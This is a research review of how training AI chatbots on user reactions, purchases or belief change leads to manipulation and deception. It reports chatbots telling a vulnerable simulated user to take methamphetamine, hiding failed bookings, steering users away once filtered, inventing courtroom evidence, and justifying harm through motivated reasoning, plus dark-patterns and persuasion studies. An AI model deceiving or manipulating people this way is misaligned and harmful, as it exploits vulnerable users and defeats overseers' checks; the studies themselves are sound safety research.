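Williams and colleagues ran the trained chatbots through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether the model's feedback on a poem or an argument becomes more positive when the user says they like it or wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

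The trained chatbots often scored about the same on the tests as the original, and when only 2% of therapy users in training had been vulnerable, there was no difference. Nothing in the tests resembled a dependent user asking for permission to do something harmful, so the tests didn't trigger the behavior. The chatbots had not just memorized a few bad replies, because what they learned carried over to new topics and sometimes to new settings. A chatbot trained only on risky acts also lied about failed bookings.

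An AI judge that read conversations like those used in training did better. It usually recognized the open encouragement in the therapy setting and the extreme agreement in the political one, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Outsiders would also have difficulty running this kind of check because they don't have the developer's training conversations.

The researchers also asked a chatbot trained in the therapy setting with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. One simulated user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it to get through his shifts. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back, and it told him to take the drug. When the profile described him as open to other ways of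 handling stress, it answered the same message by urging him to stay clean.

The chatbot rarely admitted harmful motives openly and nearly always argued that its advice was good for the user. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were, according to the profile, certain the drug would kill this user, and only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. In one of the other 19, the chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because the chatbot's reasoning changed to justify its advice even though training had rewarded only the advice.

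These transcripts are hard to interpret. The instructions repeatedly asked for the chatbot's deepest motives, which may have produced explanations it would not otherwise have given, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Even so, someone who searched the reasoning for stated bad intentions would mostly have found concern for the user.

### Safety data and AI judges

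Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, including some from HH-RLHF. This did little, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, the chatbot scored better on the standard tests while its behavior with vulnerable users hardly improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

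Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before they could be used as positive examples. In different versions, they gave it a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried counting the rejected conversations as thumbs-down instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every case.

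In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, gives the example of a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot replied that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter. Someone who has been talked out of going may never learn that the booking failed, whereas a user with a false confirmation finds out on arriving without a ticket. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for another.

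The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. For bookings and risky acts, the judge missed much of the bad behavior, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. For therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that were left. One possible explanation is that slightly more encouraging replies still earned higher ratings. A model could learn that more encouragement is better and go well beyond anything in the filtered data.

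Filtering reduced harm in some settings, but none of the methods tested made this kind of training safe. In his talk, Carroll said that every mitigation they tried had failed, which is slightly too negative.

### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025) used a reward closer to behavior in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models based each text on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and were instructed to stay faithful to it. For each source, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, each of whom chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

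El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the comments the simulated people made while deciding. Both are fairly mild forms of training, because the model imitates the better of two texts it wrote itself.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task, using GPT-4o to look for five kinds of harmful content. The win rates below are how often the audience preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. The other figures are shares of the texts.

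| Measure | Qwen: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: win rate | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
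| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media: win rate | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most kinds of harmful output became more common, but usually not by much. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57%, but that is only a change from about 9 pitches to 15. Its social media disinformation rose more clearly, from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, although its posts also became more popular. El and Zou ran each check three times, which shows how consistent GPT-4o was as a judge but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

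The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is because its sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. For sales, it lists a 6.3% increase, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is a win rate against the untrained model, not a count of additional purchases. For elections, the abstract lists a 4.9% gain in vote share, from Llama with text feedback, alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, both from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. That version of Qwen gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from the same model and method. El and Zou kept the mixed pairings in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

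Some of the labels cover more than their names suggest. A text counted as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source. This rule catches serious errors, such as a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it also catches harmless figures and misses false statements without numbers. Populist language meant phrases like "fight for the people", which aren't necessarily false.

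The false claims were mostly a by-product of the training, not the reason it worked. With text feedback, Llama misrepresented only about three more products in a thousand, far too few to account for a win rate six percentage points above 50%. Training made the pitches more vivid and specific, and some of the added details were invented. In one pitch for a watch case, for example, the trained model added that the case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention.

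### Persuading a simulated juror

Stronger training on belief change has produced a much larger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. After each turn, the juror stated a probability of voting to convict. The reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

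Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model playing the prosecutor moved a stubborn juror from 10% to about 47% on average. After 100 training steps, it moved the juror to about 96%, but it also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. The models also invented more when the researchers had them sell a house or give nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

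These results are easier to trust than most counts of false claims because the judge can compare each claim with a fixed list of evidence. Wei and colleagues also looked at which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief, after allowing for differences between cases and prompts. Invented evidence, misrepresentation and coercive language had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument was also associated with larger changes, and the reward did not distinguish between these strategies.

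Some of the models' inventions were not lies, because the models did not recognize them as false. When researchers showed them some of these invented claims and asked whether they were true, the models became worse at recognizing the false ones as training went on, especially when playing the prosecutor. Training them to spot such claims made them almost perfect at it but barely changed how they argued. Instructions and honest examples helped at first, then lost much of their effect as training continued. Subtracting points for each forbidden strategy worked better and cut the use of those strategies by more than half, but the models became much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty.

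*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which also deals with rewards that depend on the other side's decisions, reports strategic deception among language models tested and fine-tuned as bargaining agents. In the customer-service experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, by contrast, rewards that favored the business did not clearly increase deception. This may be because the simulated customers could look up the company's policy and their own records, and trusted the agent less after catching a false claim, whereas the Old Bailey juror heard only from the prosecution.

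None of these training experiments used a model close to the largest now available. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers newer models but doesn't train them on customers' reactions. It measures how often 15 existing models pushed customers toward a goal the customers could not see. GPT-6.1-sol did so in no more than 2.1% of cases in any of five conditions, while Gemini-3-Flash did so in 16% to 95%, depending on the condition. Larger models were not always better. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model pushed customers more often than the 8-billion-parameter one in all five conditions. GPT-6.1-sol's low rates suggest that a capable model need not behave this way, but the paper didn't test whether those rates would stay low after training on sales.

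### Are simulated people easier to fool?

Real people may be harder to manipulate than a language model playing a part. In the therapy setting, the researchers scripted the simulated users' weaknesses. A vulnerable overspender, for example, was someone who wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. Such users predictably gave high ratings to a chatbot that did so, which is not evidence of how real overspenders would rate it. The experiment did show that ordinary training overcame the chatbot's earlier safety training and taught it to find these users.

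Williams and colleagues reply that a few real users reacting this way would be enough. Their result with 2% of users supports this, as long as the chatbot can identify those users. But the 2% was a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many people would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators as evidence that the problem extends to real people, but others have since found serious faults in the experiment's setup, which weakens that evidence.

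The booking result depends less on the script, because even a careful customer cannot see an error that the system hides. A real traveler would discover the missing reservation later, but by then the company might already have recorded a thumbs-up and trained on it.

El and Zou's simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased, by averages of 18% and 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. Some of the harms in the main results therefore depended on who was in the simulated audience.

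El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products that the model wrote before and after training with text feedback, and chose the ones that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. El and Zou calculated a p-value of 0.00016 by treating the choices as independent. Each person made about 24 choices, so the result is less certain than that p-value suggests, but it is still reasonable evidence that what appealed to the simulated buyers also appealed to people.

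It is much weaker evidence that people would fall for the false claims. Participants spent no money and reported only what they thought they would do. At the rate GPT-4o detected in the larger test, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the harm. They also suggest that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own.

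The Old Bailey models may have found a weakness of this kind. After training, they more often used the phrase "I urge you to update your belief", which seems better suited to a language model that has to report a probability than to a human juror. Training harder against a simulated person gives a model more chances to find such quirks, so the nearly complete success with stubborn jurors is a poor guide to how persuasive these models would be with people.

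Simulations can also make people look too resistant. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, notes that simulated users may lack real people's unpredictable emotions and their ways of resisting. Someone who is lonely and has confided in a chatbot for months may be easier to influence than any character in these experiments.

A simulated buyer may be realistic enough for some future markets. El and Zou point out that people may increasingly let AI assistants shop for them, so that one language model writes the pitch and another decides whether to buy. A false claim that fools language models but not people would then still lead to a sale, and the customer would receive the wrong product.

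## How far models can move people: persuasion experiments

Several experiments have measured how much talking with a model changes real people's beliefs, and some have measured what people do afterwards. In nearly all of them, researchers told an existing model to be persuasive and did not train it on people's reactions. The main exception is the study of British political opinion described earlier, in which Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose the replies most likely to change a participant's mind.

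### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

The researchers collected 76,977 responses on 707 political issues, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in agreement, on a 0-to-100 scale, between people a model tried to persuade and a control group.

Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the average gain was only 0.63 points, and one of the two experiments found no gain.

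Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A standard result about picking the best of several draws shows how much this matters. Suppose the true effects of the candidate replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of r with them. Picking the top-scoring reply out of 12 then gains, on average,

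1.63 × r × s

If r is 0.4 and s is 1 point, each choice gains about 0.65 points. If the replies are so alike that s is only 0.2 points, each choice gains about 0.13 points. Drafting 20 replies instead of 12 raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87, so this method soon reaches its limit.

An r of 0.4 is plausible. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, such as making them more dependent on it. Language models then predicted how far each person's belief had moved, and the predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5. But those predictions were about whole conversations, and telling apart the effects of a dozen replies to the same message is probably harder.

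Tailoring the argument to the person made it only slightly more persuasive in the political study. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and also trained models and reward models on details such as age, education and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs a detailed profile to be persuasive. But a small average effect across ordinary participants could still include a large effect on a few of them, like the vulnerable 2% in the therapy simulation.

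The amount of information mattered more. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade (10.60 points compared with 8.34). Some well-known techniques, including appeals to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

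The reward model also led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not hold within a single strategy. Still, it suggests that most of the gain came from something else, perhaps which claims the models made or how they phrased them.

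### True claims and false ones

The reward model did lower accuracy, though not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and found that the open models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points when the reward model chose their replies. Their other comparisons help to put this in proportion:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
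|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Model learns to imitate the most persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Model is told to make up information (Llama-3.1-405B) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

Losses in accuracy add up when a developer combines the most persuasive model, instructions and training. With the most persuasive combinations, the effect reached 15.9 points, and models made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

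The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and after controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The simplest explanation is that a model makes more errors when it is pushed to produce a lot of evidence. This is better than finding that lies work best, but it gives little protection, because a reward based on belief change does not penalize errors.

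Listeners don't penalize inaccuracy either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people after a conversation whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

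Most of these political questions have real evidence on both sides, so a model could argue either way without inventing much. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a case where the facts mostly favor one side. Models that were allowed to lie argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing the true side was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards, than those who heard the case against it. A reward based on users' ratings would therefore not have penalized the models for promoting the conspiracy.

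When Costello and colleagues told the models to give only accurate information, the case for the conspiracy became much weaker, so here the persuasion did depend on false claims. The two results are consistent if what matters is whether the truth supports the rewarded outcome. A model rewarded for selling a good product at a fair price can do well by describing it, and may exaggerate only out of carelessness. If the product is bad, an honest description loses the sale, so training on sales would favor misleading the customer.

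The same experiments had some reassuring results. Later corrections reversed the effect of the pro-conspiracy conversations, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly after they heard the case against a conspiracy but changed little after they heard the case for it. The pro-conspiracy conversations thus changed people's beliefs more than what they were willing to share.

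### From opinions to actions

Most companies would reward a model for getting people to act, such as by buying or donating, because companies rarely observe beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with skilled human persuaders at changing both actions and beliefs. Models moved people's political opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, including four world champions. The models had an advantage because they wrote faster and wrote more. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than debaters who had spent hours practicing against the AI.

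To test whether persuasion changed what people did, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group chatted with a model about an unrelated subject. All of them then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

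Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. This is good evidence that a model can affect what people do with real money, at least in small amounts. However, text may suit a model better than it suits a canvasser, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than signing up for a monthly payment. Nobody had trained Claude on donations, so the result doesn't show which methods such training would have taught it.

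In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

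The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These figures are less conclusive than they look. With only eight strategies, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the strategies differed too little in how many signatures they produced for a strong relationship to be easy to detect.

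Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act added 21.2 points, working up from small commitments to larger ones added 20.6, and letting the model mix all the techniques added 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it.

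Rewarding a model for changing people's actions would therefore probably encourage different behavior than rewarding it for changing their beliefs. The model would be trained less to pile up claims and more to find people who are already sympathetic and get them to commit. That may be harmless, as when the model reminds someone to sign a petition she has long supported. But it can also turn into pressure, and fact-checking would not catch a model that rushes someone into a decision without making a false claim.

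### Does manipulation work better?

Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told a model to manipulate people. Their 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that presented only one side. Another third talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest talked with a version that was told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

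Afterwards, participants could take two steps that appeared to have real consequences. The organizations and products were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end. The table shows whether more people took each step after talking with the model than after reading the cards.

| Subject | Step without payment | More likely with the model? | Step involving their bonus | More likely with the model? |
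|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Yes | Donate to a civic group | No clear difference |
| Finance | Ask to see a financial adviser | No clear difference | Invest it in the chosen funds | Yes |
| Health | Ask to see a health adviser | No clear difference | Give it up for a supplement trial | No clear difference |

The model changed at least some beliefs in every subject, but only two of the six actions became more likely. The cards were a demanding comparison because they were also one-sided, and the health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a model that has little effect in one place may have more in another.

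In the conversations on public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet none of the six actions was clearly more common with the version told to manipulate. That version did better on only two measures of belief, one in finance and one in health.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to different AI assistants for financial and emotional decisions. People whose assistant had a hidden harmful aim shifted toward the harmful options, and also giving the assistant explicit psychological strategies increased the effect only slightly. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation to their conversations and found that the scores did not track how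 far people's beliefs had moved.

These results weaken the case that training on outcomes must lead to manipulation, since a model that manipulates more doesn't reliably get more of the outcome. They also pose a problem for developers, because removing recognizable manipulative tactics from a model's replies may leave most of its influence in place, and a rise in sales is weak evidence about whether customers were manipulated.

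Tactics may also differ in ways the average does not show. In the DeepMind conversations, people were less likely to change their minds or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. If these tactics caused the differences, training on outcomes would teach a model to give up guilt trips and disparage people more. But the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these exploratory comparisons for multiple testing.

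The chatbot experiments tested instructions that people had thought of, but a system that learns how to influence people can find methods nobody would have written down. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, fitted a neural network to records of how people choose in simple tasks. They used it as a simulated person and trained a second system by reinforcement learning to steer that person's choices, then tested the second system on real people. In one task, participants repeatedly picked between two options, and the system steered them toward one by deciding when each gave a reward. It used no words, and what it had learned from the simulation also worked on people. This shows that such transfer is possible, but not how well it would work for a chatbot, because a conversation is much harder to model than a choice between two buttons.

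### What lasts

In the 2025 study of political opinion, between 36% and 42% of the original effect of talking with an ordinary GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

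The study found no lasting effect on giving. About four and a half months after the first donation, participants got another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither those who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

For many behavioral rewards, it doesn't matter if the persuasion fades. A reward recorded when a customer pays is the same whether she is glad of the purchase a month later or can't remember why she made it. Scoring the conversation a month later would favor replies with lasting effects. But a lasting effect can come from a sound argument or from a false belief that nobody has corrected, so a delay alone doesn't select for honesty.

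These follow-ups also provide little evidence about lasting changes in what people want. Each measured the effects that remained after one or a few conversations, while a companion app or a shopping assistant may talk with the same person every day. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues name repeated conversation as a question for future work, since it might sustain or strengthen an effect.

### Outside the paid conversation

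In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) followed 3,160 people who used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

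Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to talk about politics.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics. It is weaker evidence about what training would do, because the researchers told the chatbot to wait for the subject to come up, and people may not often talk to a chatbot about economic policy. A model rewarded for changing opinions might learn to raise the subject itself. It might also learn to be open about its aim, since the open conversation worked much better. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency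 for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the chat, that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent, and found that disclosure makes people harder to persuade.

The size of the covert effect also bears on whether training could find it. To tell two versions of a chatbot apart by a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs roughly

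4 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference between the versions. A difference of 21 points takes about 90 people per group, and a difference of 1 point takes about 40,000. A service with millions of users could detect the smaller one, but most training runs would pick up an effective open pitch long before they picked up a slow covert campaign.

Getting people to listen may be a bigger obstacle than persuading them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Yet *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of such effects outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good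 persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Participants in most of these studies were paid to keep talking, whereas an advertisement reaches people who would never agree to a ten-minute debate.

The argument is strong for politics but weaker for commerce. The sales agent Javo, described earlier, raised revenue on real websites, where it talked to shoppers who had questions about the products and were not paid to chat. The petition experiments suggest that people who are already sympathetic are the easiest to move to action, and a company that trains its assistant on purchases regularly deals with such people.

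## What dark-patterns research shows about optimizing for compliance

Companies were using purchases and sign-ups to choose between web page designs long before they could train language models on that behavior. In an A/B test, a company shows visitors different versions of a page at random and keeps the version that gets the most sign-ups. A designer then proposes another change, and the company runs another test. This is a slow, manual form of behavior-based training in which pages are the outputs and sign-ups are the reward.

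As with the false stock notice discussed earlier, a company can deceive users without intending to. Suppose a designer tidies a sign-up page by moving the monthly price from the headline to a footnote, and sign-ups rise. The company knows that the new page sold more, but not whether visitors liked the cleaner layout or overlooked the price. If they overlooked the price, the company has adopted a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines the term more narrowly, as covering only interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, so the footnote would count only once someone at the company understands why it works.

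### Mild and aggressive pressure to sign up

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran two experiments on samples of American adults weighted to resemble the online population. In the first, people answered questions for ten minutes, mostly about privacy. The researchers then told them that an algorithm had found them unusually concerned about privacy and that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly. Both claims were false, and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

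One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. Their first screen had a box already ticked for "Accept and continue (recommended)" and offered "Other options" in place of a decline button. Choosing "Other options" led to a screen where people could refuse only by stating that they did not wish to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version began with the same two screens. Anyone who still refused faced up to three more screens of text, each with a ten-second countdown, and then a final prompt where "No, cancel" counted as accepting.

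Strahilevitz (2022), in slides also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, gives the results:

| Measure | Plain choice | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting dropouts as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Quit the survey | Not given | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (out of 7) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

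The mild version more than doubled acceptance and made hardly anyone angrier. A company testing it against the plain version would usually detect the extra sign-ups with about 100 visitors per version, but would need about 57,000 per version to detect the difference in anger, if there is a real one.

Adding complaints to the reward would therefore remove the aggressive version and keep the mild one. Suppose the company scores each version by the percentage of people who accept, counting dropouts as refusals, and subtracts two points for each percent who express anger. The plain version scores −0.4, the mild one 12.8 and the aggressive one 11.4. The plain version would win only if the company subtracted about 36 points for each percent instead of two.

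In the experiment, only people who had refused the plan were in a bad mood. Those who accepted it felt much the same, and were equally willing to take part in further research, whichever version they had seen. A customer satisfaction survey would not have revealed a problem even with the aggressive version, because the people it annoyed had not become customers.

### Which tactics worked

The second experiment, with 3,777 people, measured the effect of each tactic separately. Each person was offered a free month followed by a charge of either $8.99 or $38.99 a month, and the offer used up to three tactics. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, obstruction and trick questions worked best. The hidden-information version showed the price only in small gray print at the bottom of the page. The obstruction version replaced "Decline" with "Other options" and added more steps.

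Guilt-inducing wording and claims about how many others had joined moderately increased acceptance. A false warning that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds did not increase acceptance, so a company selecting for sign-ups would have had no reason to keep it.

The researchers gave about half the participants the trick question, which was whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes, which signed them up, but only half of those people knew afterwards that they had accepted. A company would have recorded all of them as sales.

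Participants in the hidden-price group were in a better mood than the control group. A reward based on sign-ups or on immediate ratings would therefore favor hiding the price, as it favored the false claim about the streaming contract in the earlier example. Only a later event, such as a cancellation after the first bill, could count against hiding it. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month, but Strahilevitz expects far fewer would have.

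The price itself made little difference. Acceptance was 19.8% at the lower price and 17.3% at the higher one, a gap that could be due to chance.

Education mattered more. Among people with no more than a high school diploma, acceptance rose from 7.2% in the control condition to 17.8% with dark patterns. Among those with a bachelor's degree or more, it rose from 17.8% to 22%. The least educated group was the least likely to accept the plain offer, so they weren't simply easier to sell to. In the first experiment, less educated people were also more likely to accept the mild version, even after the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics. A system that could choose a different page for each visitor would increase acceptance most by using these tactics on people with less education.

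Nobody in these experiments received a bill, and people partway through a survey may put up with more than shoppers do, so the percentages would differ on a real website. But because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the page design must have caused the difference in people's choices.

Strahilevitz classes obstruction and nagging as rarely or never fraudulent, so checking a page for false claims would not catch them.

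### How common dark patterns are

Mathur and co-authors (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on 11.1% of them, more often on popular sites, according to The Regulatory Review's *Dark Patterns Cannot Stay in the Dark* (2022). *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, and an average of more than seven per app. The two studies examined different products, so they don't show a trend, and both are now old.

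The link with popularity is consistent with testing selecting for dark patterns, because busy sites can run more tests and detect smaller gains. But busy sites also have larger design teams and more competitors to copy, and researchers can't tell from a count of finished pages how each page came about.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants. Users often say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and 11.5% of those with Flourish, a newer well-being app. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

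They then tested six apps. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether the character's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They classified 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper reports an average of 37%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31%. Each conversation was new and short, so the rates might be higher or lower for long-term users.

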